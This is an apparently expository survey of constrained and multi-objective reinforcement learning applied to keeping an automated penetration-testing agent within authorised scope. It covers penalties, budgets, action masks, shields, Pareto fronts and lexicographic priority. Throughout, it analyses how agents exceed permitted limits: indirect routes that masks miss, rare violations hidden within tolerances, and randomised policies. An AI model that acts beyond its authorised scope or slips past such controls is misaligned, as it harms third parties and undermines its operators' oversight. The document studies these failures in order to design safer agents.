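Suppose a client tolerates at most three stray probes per test. The best next action then depends on how many the agent has already sent, which the ordinary state doesn't include. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) adds the remaining damage budget to the state and reduces it by one for each unit of damage. The agent then needs no other memory of the past to choose optimally.

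*Saute RL* (2022) does the same for costs of any size. It starts a variable z at the budget d and updates it after each action:

z ← (z − c)/γ,

where c is the cost of the action and γ the discount factor for costs. With γ = 1 this is plain subtraction. The method then reshapes the training signal so that no separate constraint remains. Because the starting budget is an input, one trained policy can work with several budgets. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) argues that the extra variable is often crucial for limits on the average too, and tunes the budget during training.

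The size of the penalty for going over budget determines which constraint the agent satisfies. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that an infinite penalty weight gives the almost-sure constraint, and that a large enough finite weight keeps the share of violating episodes below any chosen α. Its formula for the finite weight divides by the budget, so it gives no answer for a budget of 0. The proof still works in that case if every violating episode has a cost of at least 1, and the sufficient weight is then the most reward that violating can add, divided by α. In the partner example, a 1% limit gives a weight of 35/0.01 = 3,500. The best policy there stops violating once the weight exceeds 35, so the bound is safe but a hundred times larger than necessary.

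With a budget of 0, the extra variable records only whether the agent has already gone out of scope. It has the same value in every test until the first violation, so it can't help prevent that violation. Budget variables are more useful for what clients tolerate in small amounts, such as probes or network load.

Zero violations are also difficult to guarantee when an agent learns from experience. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes earlier work with guarantees on how many samples an agent needs to learn the smallest workable damage budget. These guarantees assume that every possible event has a known minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, about 300 trials without contact are good evidence that a scan is harmless, but without a minimum, no number of trials is enough.

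### Limits at each state

Other methods keep the limit on the average but divide it among the states, so that the training program can check each state separately. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, give every state x an allowance L(x), which they call a Lyapunov function after a tool from control theory. It has to satisfy

L(x₀) ≤ d and c(x) + γ · E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x) for every state x,

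where x₀ is the starting state and x′ the next one. The allowance at the start is within the budget, and each state's allowance covers the cost there plus the average allowance that the agent needs afterwards. Any policy that respects these limits therefore has an expected cost within d.

The allowances come from a baseline policy that already meets the budget, with some slack added for improvement. The program then either adjusts the policy's parameters to bring them back within the limits or corrects individual actions. Chow and colleagues claim that every update nearly satisfies the constraint, apart from errors in the neural networks, whereas the Lagrangian method doesn't guarantee this for intermediate policies during training.

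For scope, the baseline would be an agent that does nothing. If d = 0, the allowance is 0 at the start and therefore at every state the agent can reach, so the agent can take only actions with an expected future cost of exactly 0. The method then becomes an action filter based on the cost critic, and it would block permitted actions wherever the critic even slightly overestimates their cost.

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, estimate the cost that the agent has probably incurred on the way to each state, and require that this and the expected future cost together stay within the budget. The policy remains within the budget if each update is small enough. The largest safe change in the action probabilities at any state is

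(d − J_c)/(2 · c_max · T²),

where J_c is the current expected cost, c_max the largest cost per step and T the length of an episode. With 100 steps, a largest cost of 1 and a slack of 0.1, an update may move 0.0005% of the probability. With a budget of 0 there is no slack, so the guarantee covers only updates that change nothing. Satija and colleagues also discuss larger updates, which have a weaker guarantee.

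The backward estimate is also an average. If one in ten of the episodes that reach a state has already touched an off-scope host, the estimate there is 0.1, although the true figure is 1 for that episode and 0 for the other nine. Carrying the budget in the state gives the exact figure for each episode.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning* compared these approaches on an 8×8 grid in which the short route to the goal crosses pits and a long detour avoids them. The limit on the expected cost was 2. A Lyapunov method earned the most reward of the constrained methods, but its cost was more than twice the limit. Backward value functions learned slowest and exceeded the limit. The paper's two methods, which carry the accumulated cost in the state, met the limit after about 1,000 episodes. This was one small test with five runs per method, but it shows that a guarantee that holds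 for exact estimates can fail when a network has to learn them.

### Ending the episode on a violation

A simpler rule is to end the episode as soon as the agent leaves scope, so that it earns nothing more. In the partner example this is enough to prevent the violations, because an agent that touches the partner's server gets 0 instead of 60.

The rule works like a penalty equal to whatever the agent still expected to earn, which is often the wrong amount. The broad scan saves 5 points and has a 1% chance of touching an off-scope host. If the agent expects to earn 60 points in the rest of the episode, that risk lowers its expected score by only 0.6 points, so it runs the scan. An agent that has already collected its 100 points loses nothing by going off scope. If every action deducts a point and the agent has 50 actions left with no hope of earning anything, touching an off-scope host saves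 it 50 points.

In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023) trained a defender in CyberBattleSim that could reimage machines, block or allow traffic, and stop or start services. It had to keep at least 60% of the network available. If availability fell below that, the defender lost 5,000 points and the episode ended.

The defender's reward for each step was minus whatever the attacker had just earned, so it could never be above 0, and the defender could lose less by ending the episode early. An attacker trained alone earned about 320 points in a full episode of 2,000 steps on an undefended network. The same attacker earned only 73 against a defender that acted at random and broke the availability rule after about 140 steps. If breaking the rule had only ended the episode, the defender would have learned to take the network down, but the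 5,000-point penalty prevented this. Even so, a defender that stopped the attacker completely but had a 5% chance of breaking the rule would lose about 250 points on average, less than the 320 it would lose by doing nothing.

Kunz and colleagues found that the defender needed at least 300,000 training steps to avoid breaking the rule consistently. The trained defender's evaluation episodes ran their full length, so it apparently never broke the rule. However, they typically ran only 25 episodes, and seeing no violations in 25 episodes is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 11%.

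Stopping episodes also spoiled the training of the attacker, which was learning alongside the defender. The defender's early mistakes kept resetting the network, so the attacker never got far into it and scored 6, even on an undefended network. When Kunz and colleagues kept the deduction but let episodes continue, the jointly trained attacker scored 309.7 on the undefended network, about the same as an attacker trained alone. An attack agent whose own episodes stopped at the first out-of-scope action might have the same problem, because early in training it would seldom get past the first few hosts.

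### Action masks and shields

An action mask prevents the violation altogether. A policy network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) uses an example with four equally scored actions, each with a probability of 0.25. The mask replaces one score with −10⁸, which cuts that action's probability to practically 0 and raises the others to 0.33 each. The gradient for the masked action's original score is then 0, so training leaves that score unchanged.

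In the three-machine network, masking actions on the supplier's machine leaves the direct attack as the best policy, with a return of 85. The detour would have earned 7.5 points more, but the mask rules it out however much it earns, whereas every penalty discussed so far has had to exceed the gain from violating the constraint. A policy network normally gives every action some probability, and the mask sets the probability of the masked actions to zero. In a Lagrangian method, it would also stop early random violations from driving up the multiplier.

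Masks can make learning easier too. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game, where most possible commands are invalid. With a mask, the agents reached the full return of 40 on all four map sizes. With penalties for invalid commands instead, they reached 40 only on the smallest map, with a deduction of 0.01. No penalty led to a return above 1 on the larger maps, and with a deduction of 1 the agents earned nothing even on the smallest. Kunz and colleagues found that penalties also hindered learning in CyberBattleSim. An attacker that lost 1 point per invalid action scored 0, because it never tried connecting to another machine, which is often invalid. Without a deduction, the scores were 283 and 359, depending on how the program credited the valid action it substituted for an invalid one.

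Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* that when training lowers the probability of an action in states where it is invalid, the network's shared parameters lower it everywhere, including in states the agent hasn't reached yet where it needs that action. In one game, the probability of descending a staircase while standing on one fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 in the first 50 million frames. An attack agent with a large penalty for exploiting off-scope hosts could unlearn the same exploit for hosts in scope.

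These experiments concern actions that achieve nothing, whereas an agent has an incentive to act against an off-scope host because doing so achieves something. The theory of Zabounidis and colleagues requires the bad action to be worse than some permitted one. For off-scope actions, this is true only if the reward deduction exceeds the exact-penalty threshold.

A shield is a more general filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates the smallest probability of a violation within the next few steps for each action and blocks actions that are too risky. Looking 17 steps ahead took under a second in a two-player game of Snake, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps.

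A robot has to look ahead because it may be moving too fast to stop before a wall. An attack agent can nearly always stop, so a mask on its current action is usually enough. The exceptions are actions that continue on their own, such as launching a script that keeps contacting new machines.

With a perfect filter, the agent gives up only what the constraint requires. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* mentions a shield that guarantees safety and still allows the best constrained policy if the safety dynamics (how actions lead to costs) are known.

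### Combining a mask with a cost

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Braking Scenario*, used both a mask and a Lagrangian cost to constrain adversarial agents. The agents drove simulated vehicles around a self-driving car and tried to make it crash without breaking the traffic rules themselves. Before each choice, the mask removed illegal manoeuvres from a list of 23 actions.

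The car's collision rate rose from 5% to 75% with one adversarial vehicle and to 85% with several. The cost in this design rises when an adversarial vehicle fails to interfere promptly and when the time to a collision is long, so it doesn't measure harm or rule-breaking. The Lagrangian part therefore pushed the agents to be more dangerous, and only the mask restrained them. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the agents broke a traffic rule, so the results show that a masked agent can still be an effective adversary, but not that the mask prevented violations.

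The same architecture would suit an attack agent if the cost counted scope violations. The mask would block every action against a target known to be off-scope, and the cost would discourage violations that the mask can't detect, such as a broad scan that sometimes reaches a neighbour's machine.

### What a mask needs and where it fails

Masking requires a scope that a program can read and knowledge of what each action will do. A simulator like StochNASim provides both, and masking one of the eight hosts there removes 12 of the 96 actions. The program has to look up the current scope at every step, since permission can change during a test.

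Such a mask does not prevent indirect contact, for example through a redirect or the broad scan. A probabilistic shield could block the scan if it were given the 1% chance of contact, but its threshold applies to each action separately and does not limit the total risk. An agent that took 50 actions, each with an independent 1% risk, would have about a 40% chance of at least one violation.

If nobody knows who owns a host, the filter needs a default rule. Forbidding every host that isn't on the client's list is safer, but the agent loses some permitted work until a human extends the list. Some shields learn what to block. The one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates a model of the environment from the agent's own data and keeps adjusting, which requires some exploration of actions that it currently forbids. That is acceptable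 in a simulator, but in a live test the agent would have to touch off-scope hosts to learn that they are off-scope. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes the opposite error, in which an inaccurate shield blocks safe actions that the best policy needs.

Actions are hardest to mask for language-model agents, because a command's targets may become clear only when it runs. A filter on network connections is more reliable, since it catches contact with a forbidden machine whichever command caused it. But it can't catch forbidden actions on permitted machines, such as reassigning the ticket in ScopeBench's helpdesk task.

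Harder training makes these gaps matter more. A mask removes the reward for the violations it detects, however large that reward is, but the agent still maximises reward over everything else, including any indirect route the mask misses.

### What an agent learns behind a mask

An agent trained with an action mask never learns what would happen if it attacked an off-scope host, because the mask removes that option. Researchers have tested how such agents behave without the mask.

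Huang and Ontañón's harvesting agents kept some of their skill without the mask, but their return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest. On the largest map, they wasted about 150 commands per game of at most 200 steps on units that they couldn't select. Those commands did nothing in the game, but if each had been an attack on an off-scope host, the same agent would have committed about 150 violations per test. Zabounidis and colleagues' agents did worse, with one agent's return falling from 45.6 to −0.9 in a game with 43 actions.

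The agents in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* are closer to the case of scope, because the moves a shield blocks can help them earn points. One Snake agent earned points for cutting off its opponent, which meant taking risks near it. When tested without a shield, it won 870 of 1,000 games if it had trained without one. If it had trained with one, it won only 698 and collided more often. It won 776 if training had deducted 100 points for every move that a strict shield blocked. When tested with a shield, all the versions won between 906 and 925. The paper concludes that the shield has to stay on after training.

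The deduction may have helped so little because it applied to moves that could lead to a collision some steps later. An attack on an out-of-scope host is itself the violation, so a deduction for blocked attempts might teach an attack agent more.

An attack agent would probably transfer the wrong habit, because it learns in training that exploiting reachable hosts earns reward, and the mask prevents it from learning that the supplier's machine is an exception. Even if each host's state includes an authorisation flag, training gives the network no reason to use it, because the mask already blocks actions against unauthorised hosts.

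Zabounidis and colleagues provide that reason by training the same network to predict which actions the mask allows. In the 43-action game, their agent earned 43.2 with its own predictions in place of the mask and 48.8 with the real one. The predictions were about 99% accurate, which is good enough for a game. But they would be a poor safeguard if they were wrong about off-scope hosts one time in a hundred, and an agent that kept training against its own predictions would have an incentive to find the errors.

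For an agent that picks from a list of actions, this matters mainly when the mask is wrong, incomplete or switched off, because then only the agent's training keeps it in scope. A designer can test that training in a simulator by recording the probability the policy gives to forbidden actions before masking, or by switching the mask off and counting violations.

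## Multi-objective training: weighted sums, Pareto fronts and strict priority

With a penalty weight, a budget or an action mask, the designer has to decide before training how the agent should treat scope. Multi-objective reinforcement learning can postpone that decision by treating reward and scope violations as separate objectives and training several policies that balance them differently. Someone can then compare the policies and pick one.

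### Rewards as vectors

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) describes a multi-objective Markov decision process as an ordinary one whose reward is a vector, with one number per objective. For an attack agent, the vector could be (r, −c), where r is the ordinary reward and c is the cost of scope violations. The minus sign makes higher numbers better on both objectives. The value of a policy is then also a vector, (J_r, −J_c).

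Two policies scored on several objectives can't always be ranked. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

In the partner-server example, the penalty weight had to be above 35 to keep the agent in scope. Suppose the agent can now also log in to the partner's server with a password it has found, read a network map, log out, and attack the target through the client's own hosts. The map raises its success rate from 60% to 70%, and the log-in counts as half a violation in the cost function. The agent's three options are to stay in scope (reward 60, cost 0), use the limited log-in (reward 70, cost 0.5) or make full use of the server (reward 95, cost 1).

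All three are on the Pareto front because, among them, more reward always comes with more cost. An agent that took over the partner's server but then succeeded only 80% of the time would not be on it, because full use earns more reward at the same cost.

### Choosing after training

With a constraint, the designer sets a budget first and training returns one policy. Roijers and colleagues point out that a constraint already ranks policies, since any policy that breaks a limit is worse than every policy that meets all of them, regardless of reward. A vector of objectives gives no such ranking until someone supplies a preference. If that preference is hard to write down, training can produce a set of policies for the user to choose from.

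Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, compare this with the usual practice, in which an engineer guesses a reward function, trains an agent and adjusts the reward until the agent's behaviour seems acceptable. They call this process semi-blind and object that it leaves engineers making decisions that belong to others. The engineer can also stop too early. In one clutch-control project, a single hand-made reward gave acceptable results, but a later study that tried several preference functions found better policies.

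Keeping objectives separate also makes an agent's choices easier to examine. At a penalty weight of 35, the limited log-in scores 52.5 and staying in scope scores 60, but a client can learn very little from those totals. The separate values show that the log-in would bring ten more successes per 100 tests, along with 100 unauthorised log-ins. Seeing the policies can also lead people to change the objectives. Hayes and colleagues imagine a traffic controller that keeps average pollution low but exposes a school to too much of it, so the designers split pollution into two objectives. A client might similarly decide to count stray scans and break-ins separately.

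For scope, though, the choice isn't really the client's, because the partner is the one who would be harmed. The methods in both surveys aim to serve the preferences of the user who picks the policy, and the partner has no say. The front is more useful to a client for planning. If 35 of every 95 successes depend on the partner's server, the client has a good reason to ask the partner for written consent.

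Training a whole Pareto front also means deliberately training agents that leave scope. This does no harm in a simulator, but some of the resulting policies violate the scope in every test, and the designer could easily choose one of them by mistake.

### What a weighted sum misses

The simplest preference is a weighted sum of the objectives. Roijers and colleagues use positive weights that add up to 1. Dividing the sum by the weight on reward gives J_r − w · J_c, the score used in training with a fixed penalty. One way to find the Pareto front is to train an agent for each of many values of w.

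| Policy | Reward | Cost | Score at w = 20 | Score at w = 35 | Score at w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in scope | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Limited log-in | 70 | 0.5 | 60 | 52.5 | 45 |
| Full use | 95 | 1 | 75 | 60 | 45 |

The limited log-in beats staying in scope only if w is below 20, and beats full use only if w is above 50, so no weight makes it the best option. A designer who raised w gradually would see the agent switch from full use in every test to none, and might conclude that no option existed in between.

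On a plot of reward against cost, the straight line from staying in scope to full use reaches a reward of 77.5 at a cost of 0.5. The limited log-in is 7.5 points below that line, so no weight can select it, because a weighted sum selects only policies on the outer edge of the plotted points. If the map had raised the success rate to 80%, the log-in would have been above the line, and any weight between 30 and 40 would have selected it.

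*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when policies must be deterministic but can reach all of them when policies may randomise. With randomisation, the limited log-in is no longer on the front, because an agent that makes full use of the partner's server in half of its tests and stays in scope in the others has the same average cost, 0.5, and earns more, 77.5 on average.

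Weighted sums then have a different weakness, which Qiu and colleagues describe as a lack of control. Staying in scope, full use and every mixture of the two still tie at w = 35, so the designer can't use the weight to select a particular mixture. Roijers and colleagues suggest training only the policies at the corners of the front, which in the example are staying in scope and full use, and choosing between them at random at the start of each test.

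### Distance from an ideal point

Chebyshev scalarisation (also spelled Tchebycheff) can select the limited log-in even without randomisation. It starts from an ideal point that combines the best achievable value on each objective, here a reward of 95 and a cost of 0. It then measures how far a policy falls short on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and keeps only the largest:

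D(π) = max(95 − J_r(π), w · J_c(π)).

Training searches for the policy with the smallest distance D. At w = 50, D is 35 for staying in scope, 25 for the limited log-in and 50 for full use. The limited log-in has the smallest D for every weight between 25 and 70.

This matters when a client wants a compromise, for example between speed and network load. The method has a serious drawback for scope, because the weight needed to keep a deterministic agent in scope rises from 35 to 70, and no finite weight is enough if the agent can randomise. If the agent makes full use of the server in a share θ of tests, its distance from the ideal point is the larger of 35 · (1 − θ) and w · θ, which is smallest at θ = 35/(35 + w). This share is 41% at w = 50 and still 3.4% at w = 1,000. Qiu and colleagues avoid the problem by placing the ideal point slightly beyond the best achievable values. With a margin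 of 0.01 on each objective, the agent stays in scope once w reaches 3,501, about a hundred times the exact-penalty threshold.

The distance can also be unaffected by violations, because it counts only the largest shortfall. Suppose the agent could read the same map more carefully, at a cost of 0.4 instead of 0.5. At w = 40, both versions of the log-in are 25 away from the ideal point, since the reward shortfall is larger than either cost term. Roijers and colleagues add a small multiple of the sum of all the shortfalls, which breaks such ties in favour of the careful log-in.

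The distance is also harder to train on, because it doesn't add up over time as rewards do. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent earns (0, 3) at one step and (3, 0) at the next, and the ideal point is (3, 3). The agent's total reward equals the ideal point, so the distance is 0, but the distances for the separate steps add up to 3.03. Standard algorithms learn from a running sum, so they need changes.

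Experiments reflect these difficulties:

- In small discrete environments, *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) found that the Chebyshev method reached several solutions that weighted sums missed, but not all of them. Both methods also lost some solutions that they had already found. A method that learns the front directly settled after 60,000 steps, compared with 150,000 for the other two.
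- Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, report that fixed Chebyshev objectives often make the training of neural networks unstable. Their robots use a smoothed version of the maximum that becomes sharper when the objectives agree and smoother when they conflict.
- *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024) compared the two methods on simulated network defenders. The Chebyshev policies clustered more at the extremes of the front, and a few earned marginally higher returns.

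The defence study also tested a method that repeatedly keeps the best policies found so far and learns from them. In an environment with a lot of chance, the method had trouble separating good policies from lucky ones. An attack agent would face the same problem with the broad scan, which seldom touches an off-scope host and so can look safe by luck.

The ideal point is usually unknown at the start. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a resource-allocation benchmark, estimates it from the best results so far and updates it as they improve. For an attack agent, this means stronger optimisation makes staying in scope look worse. If the agent discovered a detour that earned 100, the in-scope policy would be 40 from the ideal point instead of 35, even though its behaviour would be unchanged.

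### What a random mix does to the partner

On average, the random mix of full use and staying in scope has the same cost as the limited log-in and earns 7.5 more points of reward. Whether the partner is better off depends on what happens in individual tests. Over 100 tests, the mix leads to 50 complete takeovers of the partner's server, while the limited log-in leads to 100 short visits and no takeovers.

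Hayes and colleagues distinguish two ways of applying a preference u to a vector of results R. The usual one applies u to the average result, u(E[R]), and suits a user who cares about results over many runs. The other applies u to each run and then averages, E[u(R)]. A commuter with a relaxed employer can be late on some days if early days make up for it, but one who is fined for each late arrival needs every journey to be on time. A partner whose server is taken over resembles the second commuter, since a quiet test next week doesn't undo the damage. A limit on bad episodes would make the same distinction. A maximum cost of 0.5 in any test allows the limited log-in but not the mix, while a rule that at most half of tests may involve any contact allows the mix but not the limited log-in.

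The designer can sometimes fix this in the cost function. Suppose a takeover does the partner ten times as much harm as the log-in. The original costs of 1 and 0.5 then understate the difference in harm, which partly causes the blind spot in this example. If the takeover keeps its cost of 1, the log-in should cost 0.1, and it then scores 70 − 0.1w. A plain weighted sum selects the log-in for any weight between about 28 and 100.

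This repair works because each test contains at most one incident. If harm depends on how incidents accumulate, the cost must depend on the episode's history, and ordinary methods that handle future rewards separately from past ones no longer apply. Hayes and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had done little work on the single-run criterion and had not yet defined the set of policies that would cover every such preference.

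Randomising may also be unacceptable in itself. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a reservoir controller with some chance of opening the gates and flooding a town, which nobody should consider however good its other outcomes are.

### CLAP: several objectives, none of them scope

Researchers have trained attack agents with several objectives. Yang and Liu (2022), in *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing*, wanted agents that attack in varied ways, because defenders who train against a single attack path learn little about others. Their agent, CLAP, combines a standard policy-gradient algorithm with a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states. It also has a "coverage mask" that reduces the attention the agent gives to actions it has already taken, without forbidding them.

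For their multi-objective experiment, Yang and Liu modified CAGE, a simulated network from a 2021 research challenge, by replacing its single reward with two. The agent received one reward for compromising the target hosts, minus a small penalty per action, and another for each host on which it gained privileged access. The paper calls these objectives depth (reaching the target in few actions) and breadth (gaining footholds across the network).

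CLAP's critic estimates a separate value for each objective and combines them using the Chebyshev distance from the best values seen so far, plus a small offset. Yang and Liu trained agents with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, kept the best, and compared them with agents trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards. On their plot of actions needed against footholds gained, Chebyshev agents dominate some of the weighted-sum agents. Yang and Liu give no numbers for this comparison and don't report how many training runs it covers.

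They attribute the advantage to the Chebyshev critic's ability to handle fronts that bend inwards, but that can't be the whole explanation. Although a weighted sum with positive weights can miss parts of the front, no policy that maximises it can be dominated. The dominated agents must therefore have failed to maximise their own weighted sum. This points to a difference in how well the two methods learned, or how long they were trained, rather than in which policies they could express.

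The published update rule also uses the Chebyshev distance, which is smaller for better states, where the algorithm expects a value that is larger for better states. Followed literally, the rule would steer the agent away from the ideal point. The code may use the opposite sign, as Roijers and colleagues' version does.

Neither objective covers scope, and both can reward leaving it. An agent rewarded for reaching the target quickly gains from a shortcut through a partner's server, and one rewarded for breadth gains just by compromising that server. In the partner example, a reward of 10 points per foothold would raise the value of full use from 95 to 105 and the exact-penalty threshold from 35 to 45.

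*Behaviour-diverse automatic penetration testing* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, names the coverage mechanism in its subtitle instead of the multiple objectives. According to its abstract, the method uses nearly 35% fewer attack operations than earlier methods and effectively tests networks of up to 500 hosts. The abstract still describes Pareto-dominant strategies, but the 35% figure measures efficiency, not the balance between objectives. On a network of that size, an agent that collects footholds would have many more chances to gain one on a machine that belongs to somebody else.

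A designer could add scope to CLAP as a third objective, with a negative reward for violations. Drawing the weights evenly would then produce many agents that give scope too little weight to stay inside it. The designer would have to count violations in a separate evaluation and discard those agents.

### Changing the balance at deployment

Another way to choose after training is to combine two finished policies while the agent is running. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, did this with defenders on a simulated network. They trained one policy on the simulator's reward, which ignored three critical servers, and built another that favours actions protecting those servers. At each step, the agent draws its action from

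(1 − α) · π_reward + α · π_protect,

and an operator can change α without retraining.

In these experiments, the share of protective actions rose almost in proportion to α, while reward fell slowly at first and steeply near α = 1. Adding a bonus for protective actions during training instead gave an alignment score (the share of steps with a protective action) of about 0.91 on a network of 16 hosts, with less loss of reward, but the score fell sharply on the largest networks. With α = 1, it stayed near 1 on networks of up to 61 hosts. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too rare and diluted on larger networks for the agent to learn from it. A cost for rare scope violations could become too diluted in the same way.

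Mixing action probabilities is a poor way to enforce scope. If the reward policy would attack a partner's server with probability 0.5 at some step, α = 0.9 still leaves a 5% chance of attack, and the agent may face the same choice many times in one test. Mujtaba and colleagues also tried switching to the protective policy once a critical server has been hit, but for an attack agent the equivalent rule would act only after the violation. Varying α also may not trace the true Pareto front, because averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not generally average their results.

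### Scope first, reward second

Strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, ranks the objectives, so there is no trade-off to choose. A lexicographic agent looks for the policies with the lowest expected cost and uses reward only to choose among them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) derives such objectives from axioms about rational preference, with safety requirements as the motivating case, and traces the idea in reinforcement learning to work from 1998. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms for agents that estimate the value of each action and for agents that adjust a policy directly, and proves that the algorithms converge to lexicographically optimal policies.

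The argument for strict priority is that it needs no exchange rate between reward and violations. In the partner example, it makes staying in scope the better choice both before and after the client hardens its hosts, whereas a penalty weight would have to rise. The choice also stays the same if the target becomes a thousand times more valuable. This helps if the agent keeps finding more rewarding detours as it is trained harder.

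An agent that does nothing has a cost of 0, so the lowest possible cost in a penetration test is always 0, and strict priority selects the same policy as a budget of 0. But an agent that estimates action values can apply strict priority without a Lagrange multiplier, which early violations could drive up permanently. In each state, the agent discards every action whose estimated cost is above the lowest, then takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward.

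Because the agent has only estimates of cost, small errors in them can decide which action strict priority selects. Suppose ten permitted actions all have a true cost of 0, and the cost critic's estimates have random errors of up to 0.01. Strict priority selects the action with the lowest estimate, whatever its reward, so the chance that it is also the best action for reaching the target is one in ten. In a weighted sum with a penalty weight of 50, the same errors would shift each action's score by at most half a point.

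Some of the problem would remain even with perfect estimates. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* notes that a lexicographic agent prefers an infinitesimal gain on its first objective to a large gain on its second. If the first objective is to stay in scope and every scan has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an out-of-scope address, the agent's best policy is to do nothing.

The usual solution is to allow some slack, so that the agent keeps every action whose estimated cost is within a tolerance of the lowest and chooses among them by reward. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2022) requires each objective to be optimised only "reasonably well" before the next one counts, and enforces this with Lagrange multipliers. It puts the agent's original task first and robustness to disturbances second, on the grounds that robustness does not justify unlimited losses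 in task performance. Staying in scope should instead come before the task. A thresholded version fixes the tolerance in advance, so that all costs below, say, 0.01 count as equal.

Slack solves the problem of the ten permitted actions. A tolerance of 0.05 would still rule out taking over the partner's server, which has a cost of 1, however much reward the takeover brought. Slack is much less effective against rare violations. If the critic's errors are as large as 0.05, the tolerance has to be at least that large, and the broad scan, with an expected cost of 0.01, falls well within it. The agent will then run the scan whenever it saves any effort, whereas a penalty weight above 500 would have stopped it.

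A tolerance for each action can also add up over a long test, as can the small risks that a probabilistic shield lets through. Applying the tolerance to the whole policy avoids this, but the tolerance then works as an ordinary budget.

Within the tolerance, the agent chooses only by reward. More intensive training will therefore lead it to the actions that gain the most reward within that tolerance, including any that the cost critic wrongly rates as safe.

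## Fixed penalties against constraints in benchmark experiments

In theory, a high enough penalty weight and a budget of 0 select the same policy. The main reason to prefer the constraint anyway is that it ought to hold up better as training gets stronger. The argument has four premises:

1. More training finds violations that bring more reward.
2. A fixed penalty weight stays the same, so some violation eventually gains more than the weight deducts.
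3. A Lagrange multiplier keeps rising as long as training measures a cost above the budget.
4. The measured cost includes every real violation, and the agent's work after training resembles its training.

If all of this is true, a constrained agent stays within its budget no matter how strongly it is trained, while an agent with a fixed penalty weight eventually leaves scope. But a weight above the exact-penalty threshold makes every violation a net loss, including those that only a very strong optimiser would find. The argument therefore applies only to weights below that threshold, and how often designers choose such weights is a practical question.

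Researchers compare training methods on benchmarks, which are standard sets of simulated tasks. A benchmark can show whether one penalty weight suits several tasks, whether violations persist during training, how quickly a multiplier adjusts, and what a trained agent does when conditions change. It can't show what happens when a detector misses violations, because the simulator calculates the cost exactly.

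### Torque limits for six robots

In an early direct comparison from 2018, Tessler and colleagues limited the average motor torque of six simulated robots to 25%. They tested fixed penalty weights and a multiplier that started at 0. Each run lasted 1 million steps, and the table gives the final torque and reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Adaptive multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
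| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94.4 | 32.8%, 16.5 | 2.4%, 11.7 | 24.0%, 72.7 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

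The multiplier met the limit on three robots and exceeded it by at most 1.7 points on the others. On the humanoid, it was the only method that met the limit. On the swimmer, it earned six times as much reward as the only fixed weight that met the limit. The ant did about equally well with the multiplier and with either fixed weight. The walker did badly with the multiplier, ending slightly over the limit with a reward of 592. With no penalty, it stayed under the limit and earned 3,364.

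Tessler and colleagues tried only three fixed weights, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100, so fixed weights had little chance of doing well. On the half-cheetah, the smallest weight gave a torque of 40.8%, and a weight of 0.1 stopped the robot from learning to run. These two weights differ by a factor of 10,000, and one between them might have matched the multiplier. The experiment shows that none of the three weights suits all six robots, but not whether a well-tuned weight would lose to a multiplier on any one of them.

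Tessler and colleagues also explain why a suitable weight should be hard to find. Robots that earned more reward needed a larger weight to stay within the limit. Reward also rises during a single run, so a weight large enough for the end of training can be so large at the start that the agent learns only to avoid the cost. This supports the first two premises, but they didn't extend the training to see whether violations returned. Later work uses much longer runs, 40 million steps for Stooke and colleagues and 10 million in *CSPO*, but none of these studies keeps training the same fixed-weight agent to find out when its weight stops being enough.

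### Rewards ten times larger

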